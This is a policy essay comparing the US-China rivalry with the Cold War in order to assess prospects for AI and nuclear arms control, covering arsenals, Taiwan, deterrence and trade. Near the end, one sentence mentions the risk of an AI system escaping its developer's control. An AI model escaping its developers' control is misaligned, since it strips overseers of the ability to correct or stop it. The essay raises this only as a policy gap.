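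Westad (2019), in *The Sources of Chinese Conduct*, puts most weight on what each ruling party believed. Soviet leaders thought capitalism had to lose everywhere before their country could be safe, so even détente could only be a pause. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power and dominate its region, but does not believe the American system must fall for it to do so. Westad also thinks the world is becoming multipolar, with several strong powers instead of two. But he considers China a closer match for the United States than the Soviet Union was in the late 1940s, and he worries about its nationalism. By 2026 he had settled on a different parallel, the years before the First World War, according to The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026).

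In *No New Cold War* (2020), the political scientist Thomas Christensen identifies three things that made the Cold War so violent: a worldwide ideological struggle, separate economic blocs and opposing alliances. Ideology recruited allies, the allies formed blocs that met along land borders such as the 38th parallel in Korea, and local wars broke out there with a superpower backing each side. Christensen finds all three conditions missing today and therefore thinks that Washington could not start a Cold War alone, even though Secretary of State Mike Pompeo more or less declared one in July 2020.

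Christensen's view of Chinese ideology rests partly on two speeches. In 2017 Xi told a party congress that China's path offered "a new option" for developing countries, which some observers took as a plan to export that path. Weeks later he told a meeting of foreign political parties that China would not ask others to copy its way of doing things. In *The Ideology Trap*, Jo and Weiss (2026) sort such evidence more clearly by asking whether an ideology claims to hold for everyone or only for one nation, and how widely a government promotes it. Soviet ideology changed over time on these measures, so they conclude there was no single Cold War to compare today's rivalry with.

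Their point shows a weakness in using the sceptics' case as a guide to arms control. Leffler compares China with Stalin's Soviet Union, and Christensen draws mainly on the 1950s and 1960s. The superpowers signed most of their arms control agreements later, when Europe had recovered and its borders had settled. Leffler and Christensen may well be right that nothing like 1947 is coming, but someone negotiating an AI agreement would want to know how China compares with the Soviet Union of 1972.

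Haiminis and Yeger (2026) argue in *The End of the Second Cold War* that a second Cold War began, perhaps with President Obama's "Pivot to Asia" in 2011, and is already over. They expect competition to continue, as it usually does between great powers.

### The rivalries domain by domain

The label matters less than the separate contests it covers, because only some of them hindered US-Soviet agreement.

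| Domain | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China | Effect on US-Soviet agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Two systems, each offered to the whole world | Party rule and nationalism, with little effort to convert others | Did not prevent the 1972 treaties |
| Alliances | NATO and the Warsaw Pact | American allies across Asia; China's one treaty ally is North Korea | Helped the superpowers spread the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
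| Proxy wars | Korea, Vietnam, Angola, Afghanistan | Nothing comparable; Chinese support for Russia in Ukraine comes closest | Helped to end détente |
| Conventional forces | Large armies facing each other in central Europe | Ships, aircraft and missiles in the western Pacific | Troop talks failed from 1973 to 1989, but missile limits went ahead |
| Technology and space | Separate industries; a race in rockets and satellites | Linked industries; competition in chips, AI, robots and space | Little; the two countries flew a joint mission in 1975 |
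| Third countries | Arms, aid and support for revolutions | Loans, ports, railways and technology | Crises in Africa and the Middle East soured relations |

The clearest advantage the United States and China have over the Cold War superpowers is that they are not fighting proxy wars. The Bulwark's *No, We're Not Nearing a Cold War with China* points out that Beijing does not back Communist rebellions around the world as Moscow did. Brands and Gaddis blame smaller states for much of the damage to détente in the 1970s: Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, Cuba sent troops to Africa, and the conduct of Afghanistan's leader helped bring on the Soviet invasion. Washington and Beijing have fewer clients that could draw them into a crisis, though Taiwan is the large exception.

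Geography affects how dangerous the remaining contest is. Christensen reports political scientist Øystein Tunsjø's argument that rivals at sea will clash more often than armies did in Europe, because nobody can mark a border on water, but that those clashes will be easier to contain. On this view, the 1972 US-Soviet rules on naval incidents are a closer model for the Pacific than the long and fruitless talks about troops in Germany.

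The lack of opposing blocs makes a world war less likely, but it also makes it harder for the United States and China to bind other countries. Freeman's *The Struggle with China is not a Replay of the Cold War* describes the present rivalry as a bilateral contest in which other countries may or may not take sides. During the Cold War, the superpowers could press their allies to give up nuclear weapons, as the United States did with West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. China could press far fewer governments to stay out of advanced AI.

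The US-China rivalry has broadened in technology. Because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is used throughout civilian industry, a limit on it would affect more of the US-China relationship than a limit on missiles did of the US-Soviet one, even though the US-China rivalry has involved fewer wars.

### Fear or incompatible aims

Whether any limit would last depends on what causes the rivalry. If the cause is a security dilemma, a government that shows its forces are defensive gives its rival a reason to relax, and inspections or advance notice can reduce the hostility itself. If the two governments instead have incompatible goals, such as each wanting to dominate the same seas, reassurance would lead the more ambitious side to conclude that it can safely push harder. A weapons limit would not resolve that conflict, which is Colin Gray's objection to arms control.

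In *The Real Origins of the US-China Cold War*, Edel and Brands list the commonly cited causes of the rivalry: Xi's ambition, the nature of Communist rule, the tragic side of international politics, and America's behaviour. The first two suggest that incompatible aims drive the rivalry, while the third suggests that fear does. The last could support either explanation.

There is good evidence that China fears the United States. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and AI, traces several of China's technological pushes to American shocks. The 1991 war against Iraq convinced Chinese commanders that they were decades behind, and China's leaders ordered a high-technology military. In 2001, an American spy plane that landed on the Chinese island of Hainan revealed how thoroughly the United States could exploit its rivals' signals. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American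 surveillance added to the alarm, and China expanded its cyber capabilities and built its own satellite navigation system. Westad notes that the party regularly accuses the United States, in its documents, of plotting to subvert China from within, so part of the fear is about the party's survival.

But Westad also believes that China is more determined to weaken America's position in Asia than Stalin ever was to weaken it in Europe. The same fleet would serve China whether it feared American carriers or wanted to drive them out, so an outsider can't tell its motive by counting ships. Beijing's response to a concession would help reveal the motive, but a government that expects to be exploited won't want to offer one.

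Détente is a partial test, because the superpowers reached their agreements while they were still hostile to each other. On 8 May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of the harbours through which Soviet supplies reached North Vietnam, then at war with the United States. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, still received him in Moscow two weeks later, and they signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I. Neither leader had given up on winning. Brezhnev told his party in 1976 that détente did not abolish the class struggle, and the Nixon administration's central purpose was still to contain Soviet power, as Business Standard's *The US during the Cold War and after* (2026) observes.

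The ABM Treaty outlasted détente and the Soviet Union itself, which suggests that incompatible aims do not rule out meaningful limits. Gray's objection does explain why the rivalry continued in Africa, the Middle East and Afghanistan, and why within eight years of the treaty it had stopped the ratification of SALT II. The theory that fear drove the rivalry accounts for the ABM Treaty, since both governments dreaded a race between missiles and defences, but it does not explain why the reassurance spread so little to other areas. The superpowers seem to have agreed on the few limits that suited them both, whatever their larger aims, and kept competing over everything else.

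For AI, this favours narrow agreements over broad ones. Both governments could want to keep pathogen design tools away from terrorists even if each hopes to dominate Asia. A limit on the overall power of AI systems is harder to agree on, because that power is one of the things they are competing for.

Mao's turn towards the United States also supported détente, and China faces no similar pressure now. Nixon announced in July 1971 that he would visit China, and in October he announced a summit in Moscow. Brands and Gaddis argue that Mao's turn left the Soviet Union vulnerable on two fronts, which gave Moscow a strong reason to improve relations with Washington. They imagine that an American opening to Russia might one day put similar pressure on China. Writing in 2019, Westad feared the opposite, a real alliance between China and Russia.

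### Two leaders and many suppliers

Arms control in the Cold War was mostly a matter for two governments, because they owned nearly all the nuclear weapons. Whether AI is similarly concentrated in two countries depends on what one measures. Christensen describes two ways to measure the distribution of power among states. Michael Beckley compares China with the United States, finds the United States much stronger, and concludes that there is only one superpower. Tunsjø compares China with the countries ranked below it and counts two superpowers, because China is far stronger than the third-ranked country. He adds that the Soviet Union was also much weaker than the United States for most of the Cold War.

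By either measure, the evidence that AI is a two-power system is mixed. The leading models come from American and Chinese developers, but computing power is more lopsided. On Kahl's figures, firms outside the United States and China together hold roughly twice the Chinese share, so China's lead over the rest of the world is much clearer in models than in computing power.

The AI supply chain runs through other countries too. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have chipmaking skills that the United States cannot easily bring home. State investors from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are putting large sums into AI companies, and an Emirati fund is a partner in Stargate, one of the biggest American data centre ventures. During the Cold War, no third country had that kind of leverage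 over the superpowers' missile programmes. Supplier states could help enforce a US-China agreement by refusing to equip anyone who broke it, or undermine it by selling to anyone left out.

How much outsiders matter depends on how fast they can catch up. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing chips have had few makers for decades, because they require factories and practical know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. So with their suppliers' help, two governments could hope to control the spread of hardware for some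 time, but they would have much less control over the spread of methods.

Russia's position has fallen furthest since the Cold War. It is not a leading AI developer, so an agreement on training the most powerful systems could probably begin without it. But an agreement to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions could not work for long without Russia, whose nuclear arsenal is far larger than China's. The US-Chinese statement of 2024 does not cover that arsenal. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, citing the Soviet "dead hand", a system built to help launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership had been killed.

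### How far the AI race is a story

Part of the rivalry may exist because people who stood to gain from it described it as one. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, collects the evidence. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by spreading its technology.

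China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer reports no move by Beijing to pool the country's computing power in one national effort, as a state-led push for AGI would require. Some Chinese executives, including those at DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but their companies have spent far less than their American rivals. Transformer has a potential conflict of interest, because its main funder also funded some of the research groups that it describes as shaping President Biden's policy.

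A threat can be real even when the people warning of it have a motive to exaggerate. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with special access to information inflated foreign dangers. The missile gap is the best-known Cold War example. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about his production lines. The US Air Force wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the charge that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind. By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had.

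The correction came too late to prevent the build-up, so a mistaken belief about a race helped to produce a real one. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, whose silos were nearly all of the 1,054 that SALT I later froze.

In 1960 Americans misjudged how many missiles the Soviet Union had, a question that satellites could settle. Most American officials today know that their country is ahead in AI, and the dispute is about what China is trying to do. Satellite photographs can't show whether Beijing intends to race for superintelligence, so any exaggerated fear about AI could last longer than the missile gap did.

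Governments race for prestige as well as out of fear or for profit. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart has studied how this motive draws them into technological competition, with the space race as a leading case. In April 1961, days after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space, Kennedy asked for a space project that the United States could win. A Moon landing added little to American security, but the whole world could watch it. The White House invoked that history in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which says America must win in AI as it won in space. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no equivalent of the flag on the Moon. That makes a prestige race in AI harder to end, because neither side can reach a point where it has clearly won and can be generous.

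Rivals can sometimes redirect their pursuit of prestige toward cooperation. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon, and although nothing came of it, American and Soviet crews met in orbit in 1975. At present the language of racing works against cooperation. The Action Plan appeared during an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, and its first line declares a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

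## Nuclear weapons, Taiwan and the risk of war

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons partly because each could destroy the other. A war between the United States and China could also turn nuclear, so both governments have a similar reason for caution. But China has far fewer warheads than the Soviet Union had in 1972 and has never accepted a numerical limit on them. It also claims Taiwan, which the United States might fight to defend.

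### Three unequal arsenals

Governments keep their exact warhead numbers secret. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running tally from FAS, give these estimates for the start of 2026:

| Country | Usable warheads | Deployed with missiles or bombers | Retired but still intact | Direction of usable stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 1,020 | Possibly rising |
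| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 1,342 | Slowly falling |
| China | 620 | 34 | 0 | Rising |

China added only about 20 warheads during 2025, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The Pentagon still expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would take nearly 100 a year. American forecasts of China's arsenal have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s.

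China's new missile silos are easier to see than its warheads. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the Pentagon believes that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) reach a total above 600 warheads only by assuming that China has made up to 160 for those silos. They think China's existing nuclear material would be enough for about 1,000 warheads. China would have to produce more material to go much higher, so the two reactors it is building at Xiapu, which it describes as civilian, may be a better guide to its long-term plans than the number of silos.

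Some American officials have said China's nuclear expansion will make it a "peer" or "near peer" of the United States. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the build-up will lead to parity. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection the Pentagon has since dropped from its reports, would be less than half the present American stockpile.

### Why China refuses limits

Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China's position is that the United States and Russia should make large cuts before asking it to accept any limit. The gap between the US and Chinese arsenals makes a compromise difficult. A freeze at present levels would leave the United States with six times as many usable warheads as China, so Beijing has no reason to accept one. Washington has little reason to offer a common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit in the last US-Russian treaty,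 because it would let China deploy about 45 times as many as it does now.

The reasons for the build-up also affect what China might accept. According to a summary by the news site Semafor, the Chinese nuclear policy expert Tong Zhao thinks Chinese leaders came to believe that their apparent weakness was encouraging the United States to be assertive, and that they want to undermine American confidence in overall US dominance. If so, American promises not to attack China's missiles would not be enough to stop the build-up, because its purpose is partly political. Zhao adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts don't know the government's nuclear strategy, so outsiders should be careful about claiming to know it.

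Another motive is fear of American missile defences. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly criticised Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, objecting to its interceptors in orbit and its plans for disabling missiles before launch (Daily Pakistan, *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*). They repeated the complaint about interceptors a year later (Gulf Today, 2026). Even a partly effective shield is a greater threat to a country with a few hundred warheads than to one with thousands, because a first strike might leave the smaller arsenal with only a handful to fire back.

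Secrecy is also an obstacle to arms control. China has never published the size of its arsenal, and any treaty limit would have to start from a declared number. A government with a small force protects it partly by keeping secret how many weapons it has and where they are.

### Whether Washington accepts vulnerability to China

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the ABM Treaty to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's missiles. American governments have generally avoided saying they accept a similar vulnerability to China, and the two countries have no treaty on missile defence.

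The closest thing to a US acceptance of vulnerability to Chinese nuclear attack is a statement from May 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side would gain by striking first. But the White House applied the phrase to the whole relationship, in a fact sheet about business and trade, so it would be a stretch to treat it as an acceptance of vulnerability. The Golden Dome missile defense program suggests that Washington would still like to escape that vulnerability.

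The United States is probably already vulnerable to Chinese nuclear retaliation, whether or not Washington admits it, because no American president could be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon that might reach an American city. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, although its population is 7 percent of America's. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads, a tenth of China's total.

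The admission would still be useful, because without it Chinese planners can read each improvement in American sensors, interceptors or AI as an attempt to take away their ability to retaliate. But it might also make Japan and other allies doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to protect them.

### New START and the Shenzhen declaration

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. When it expired in February 2026, Russia offered to keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Either country could exceed them fairly quickly. Russia could put more warheads on each missile, and the United States could do the same and reactivate empty launchers (The Washington Times, 2026). The treaty had already lost some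 of its value in 2023, when both governments stopped exchanging the figures they had previously made public.

Trump wants any replacement treaty to include China. That would turn a negotiation between two countries with roughly equal arsenals into one among three countries with unequal arsenals. If the United States insisted on matching Russia and China combined, Russia would fall behind and probably build more. Cold War negotiators never had to solve this problem, because the superpowers could treat the smaller nuclear states as a side issue.

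Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration's other three points were promises to reform the United Nations and to increase supplies of refined fuel, and a warning to the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction.

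The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin sets no date for the dialogue, limits no weapons and does not mention Taiwan or AI. It also omits the crisis-communication mechanism that Xi proposed for the three countries. Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

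The sentence on nuclear war comes from Ronald Reagan, who used it in his 1984 State of the Union address and agreed it with Gorbachev in Geneva the following year (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The Geneva statement went much further (Reagan Library, 1985). In it, Reagan and Gorbachev stressed the importance of preventing any war between their countries, "whether nuclear or conventional", and promised not to seek military superiority. They also endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms, called for early progress on intermediate-range missiles, and agreed that the resulting treaties would include effective verification.

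Two of those omissions matter for AI. The Shenzhen text covers only nuclear war, but a war over Taiwan would almost certainly start as a conventional one. The text also leaves out any promise not to seek superiority. Such a promise would be awkward for an American government whose stated aim is global dominance in AI.

The Geneva statement was also accompanied by negotiations. The two governments had agreed in January 1985 to reopen arms talks, and experts were soon studying the risk reduction centres they agreed to set up in 1987, the year of the INF Treaty. The Shenzhen declaration has no comparable negotiations to support it, and China had already endorsed its best-known sentence in a January 2022 joint statement with the leaders of the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The copy of that statement published by the Russian state news agency TASS, *Совместное заявление лидеров стран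 ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*, also contains a commitment to prevent an arms race. Russia invaded Ukraine within two months, and China went on building warheads. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of what the governments will do unless the promised dialogue produces something more specific.

### Taiwan, Berlin and Cuba

Fearon compares a great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The danger is therefore greatest where both sides care intensely about the outcome, as in his examples of Berlin, Cuba and Taiwan.

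West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by much larger Soviet forces. The American garrison could not have held the city, but an attack on it would have killed American soldiers and probably started a war. In the Cuban crisis, the United States had the stronger forces nearby. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

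Taiwan has no American garrison comparable to the one in West Berlin, and Washington deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for the island. Beijing could therefore misjudge the American response more easily than Moscow could in Berlin. Beijing also regards Taiwan as part of China, so it probably cares more about the island than Moscow did about Cuba. In Fearon's auction, this greater interest would offset much of America's advantage in warheads.

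Berlin and Cuba also had outcomes that both superpowers could tolerate. The Berlin Wall stopped East Germans from leaving and left West Berlin alone. In 1971 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France agreed on access to the city, and the first limits on missiles followed the next year. By then neither superpower was trying to change who controlled Berlin or Cuba. The United States and China would be negotiating while their most dangerous dispute, over Taiwan, was still unresolved. Beijing has never accepted Taiwan's separation as permanent, although it and Washington have lived with an ambiguous arrangement since 1979.

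The dispute came up repeatedly in 2026. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that in May China pressed Trump to suspend arms deals with Taiwan, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American policy had not changed. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "stick to doing the right thing" on Taiwan. According to Chinese state media, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

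### Ferguson's semiconductor crisis

Ferguson thinks a crisis over Taiwan is much closer than most experts assume. His scenario combines Xi's supposed fear of an American cyberattack with Taiwan's importance as the maker of nearly all the most sophisticated chips. It goes like this:

1. China announces that it will collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan. It doesn't invade or declare a blockade.
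2. The United States must either accept Chinese authority over the island's trade or use force against what Beijing calls ordinary customs inspections.
3. The war with Iran has used up many of the precision weapons that the United States would need, so its threats carry less weight.
4. China gains political control of TSMC, the company that makes the chips, and with it the hardware that gives American AI developers their advantage.

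Ferguson takes the idea of the customs duties from the historian Eyck Freymann. He dismisses two standard replies. The United States could threaten to destroy TSMC's factories, but he says American AI companies depend on them. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could stop servicing its equipment in Taiwan, but Ferguson doubts that a Dutch company would enforce American sanctions while transatlantic relations are so poor. He also rejects the view that Xi will wait for Taiwan's election in January 2028, because each month of delay gives the United States more time to attack.

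The customs plan is the most convincing part of the scenario, because it would force Washington to decide whether to shoot first. Kennedy put Khrushchev in a similar position in 1962, when he surrounded Cuba with warships and left Soviet captains to decide whether to sail on.

Xi's motive for acting now is less convincing. If he fears an American cyberattack, seizing control of Taiwan's trade is one of the most likely ways to provoke one. The factories might be of little use to him, since they need foreign machines, materials and engineers, and he couldn't be sure of getting them. China also doesn't seem desperate for chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced AI chip that Washington will license for sale to China, because China is trying to build its own. Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen five months after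 Ferguson published his warning.

Fearon's argument counts against the scenario as well. An American lead in AI would not remove China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so Xi does not have to act now to avoid being defenceless later. But he might not see it that way, and a customs crisis could start for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How AI could disturb nuclear deterrence

Deterrence works when each government is confident that some of its weapons would survive an attack and that its orders to use them would get through. AI could weaken that confidence, though Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear forces have so far used it mainly for support work such as maintenance and training simulations.

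Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive by being hard to find. An AI system that combined satellite images, radar and underwater sensors might track many of them at once. But Fearon argues that an attacker would have to find and destroy all of them at nearly the same moment, which would require thousands of pieces of equipment to work exactly as planned. A government that feared for its submarines at sea could also move some into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine-hunters could not follow.

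**Attacking command systems.** A surviving missile is useless if nobody can order its launch. AI that finds software flaws quickly, as Mythos does, might help an attacker break into the networks that carry those orders. Fearon suggests isolating these systems more strictly and using random codes printed on paper. He adds that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

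**Stopping the missiles that remain.** Better missile defences could stop a weakened retaliation more easily than a full one. But the retaliating country has many ways around them, including decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Fearon notes that America's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. A desperate government could also smuggle nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance.

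Rendall and colleagues argue that AI speeds up warfare and leaves leaders less time to think, which may tempt them to rely on a machine's judgement or let it decide. The machine might miss something that a person would grasp at once, or an enemy might deliberately mislead it. This danger exists even if nobody can carry out a successful first strike. Secret cyberattacks add to the risk, since a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems no longer work.

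Fearon's countermeasures are a good answer to the fear of a disarming strike but, as he accepts, a weaker answer to the danger of hurried decisions. He thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Some of his countermeasures could make such a crisis worse. For example, missiles programmed in advance need no further contact after launch, which protects them from hackers but also means that nobody can correct a mistake.

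His reassurance also applies only to countries that have prepared their forces to survive an attack, and China is less prepared than the other two. It stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, which makes an accidental or unauthorised launch unlikely but could leave the warheads exposed to a surprise attack. Xi's purges of the missile force give him another reason to keep them in storage. If AI makes storing them separately look unsafe, the obvious response is to put more warheads on missiles and keep them ready to fire. The Pentagon expects China to do this with many of its new weapons, and China is also developing an early-warning system. The measures that protect China's deterrent against AI could therefore give its leaders less time to discover that an alarm is false.

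### Two understandings on human control

The United States and China have twice agreed to keep people in charge of some military decisions. In one of these agreements, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If both governments keep to that agreement, neither will build a system that launches nuclear weapons without a human order. They have not arranged inspections, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a secret command system contained an automatic launch option.

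The statement does not restrict the use of AI in the steps before the decision. A program could still identify an incoming attack, recommend targets and calculate that a president has six minutes to respond. The president would make the decision, but almost all of his information would come from the program.

The understanding of November 2026 appears to cover more than the 2024 statement. Bessent described it on television the day after the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would apply to a conventional attack on Taiwan or a large cyberattack, which the 2024 statement does not cover. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the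 talks includes the understanding.

The wording is also vague. In the same interview Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" by AI and to "major military actions", which are very different commitments. Nobody has defined "major", and a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is arguably "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. He says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents.

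Taken at face value, the understanding would rule out a large attack that AI started on its own. It would not stop a drone or patrol boat from opening fire automatically in the Taiwan Strait, and such an incident could lead people to order a larger attack. It would not have prevented the false AI-generated intelligence report of spring 2026 either, because the danger was that people might believe it. Neither understanding limits the development of AI, so neither addresses the risk that a terrorist uses a model to design a virus or that an AI system escapes its developer's control.

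### Does nuclear danger help an AI agreement?

Nuclear weapons give both governments a reason to keep AI from starting a war by accident. They also reduce what either could gain from winning an AI race. If Fearon is right, a country with far better AI couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up anything vital. The leading country would then lose less by slowing down, and the other would have less reason to panic.

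That benefit depends on both sides trusting their ability to retaliate. A government that thought AI could find its submarines or disable its command systems would see falling behind in AI as a threat to its survival. The same possibility might tempt its rival, because escaping mutual vulnerability would be the most valuable military advantage since 1945. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defences. They first built more warheads and only later limited the defences.

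The United States and China are in a worse position than the superpowers were in 1972. China's deterrent is smaller and less ready, Washington has not accepted that China should be able to deter it, and the two countries have no treaty on missile defences. Nuclear danger therefore makes narrow agreements on military AI more likely, as the two understandings on human control suggest, but it does much less to support limits on how powerful AI becomes. It could make those limits harder to agree on if Beijing believes that its deterrent depends on keeping up in AI.

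A more secure Chinese arsenal might therefore make restraint in AI more likely, although American officials mostly treat the build-up as a threat. An easier way to reassure Beijing would be a mutual promise not to use AI or cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. Washington and Moscow made a comparable promise in the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement, which forbade interference with the satellites and other technical means that each side used to check compliance. But they could usually tell when someone had interfered with a satellite, whereas an intruder in a command network might stay hidden until the system failed.

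## Trade and supply-chain dependence

The Soviet Union could not do much harm to the American economy by refusing to trade. US-Soviet goods trade was about $4.5 billion in 1979, the highest total of that decade, according to the *21st Quarterly Report to the Congress and the Trade Policy Committee* (Kornis, Fullerton and colleagues, 1980). US-China goods trade was $415 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026).

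| Goods trade | US and Soviet Union, 1979 | US and China, 2024 | US and China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exports | $3.6 billion | $143.3 billion | $106.0 billion |
| US imports | $0.9 billion | $440.3 billion | $308.7 billion |
| Share of all US goods trade | 1.2% | 11.0% | 7.4% |

Because prices have risen and the American economy has grown since 1979, shares of American trade are a better comparison than dollar figures. Even after the 2025 tariffs, China's share was about six times what the Soviet share had been.

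US-Soviet trade also involved different goods from US-China trade. Grain made up more than 60 percent of American exports to the Soviet Union in 1979, and much of what the United States imported in return was gold. Soviet farmers needed American feed for their animals after a bad harvest, but few American factories would have stopped for lack of Soviet parts.

### CoCom and the attempts at linkage

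The trade was small partly because Western governments restricted it. From 1950 the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, an informal body in Paris. Members agreed not to sell listed goods to Communist countries if any other member objected. The lists included weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian products with military uses, such as computers. Each government enforced the rules itself, and some did it badly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

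The allies also disagreed about how much to restrict trade with the Soviet Union. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Their governments refused to cooperate, and he dropped the ban within months.

In the 1970s President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger offered the Soviet Union American goods and credit and expected Soviet restraint elsewhere in return, a policy they called linkage. In 1972 the Soviet Union bought about a quarter of the American wheat harvest, and the two governments signed an agreement to lower tariffs on Soviet goods. American food prices rose, while Soviet conduct in Africa and the Middle East changed little. Congress then passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975 and denied normal tariffs and government credit to Communist countries that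 restricted emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement on those terms.

In January 1980, President Carter punished the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan by blocking the sale of high-technology goods and about 17 million tons of grain. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* calls the grain embargo the first American use of food as a weapon against Moscow and says its aims were unclear from the start. Kornis and colleagues cite an official estimate that 4 to 9 million tons of grain could still reach the Soviet Union through Eastern Europe and countries outside the embargo. They expected the Soviets to get around the technology ban too, because other countries had often sold Moscow what American companies could not. The grain embargo also hurt American farmers, and Reagan ended it in April 1981 while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

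Trade seems to have made little difference to arms control between the superpowers. SALT I and the grain deal came within weeks of each other in 1972, so the hope of trade may have helped. But the two governments kept negotiating after their trade agreement collapsed, and signed SALT II in 1979. They signed the INF Treaty in 1987, while the West was still restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom.

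### Who depends on whom for AI

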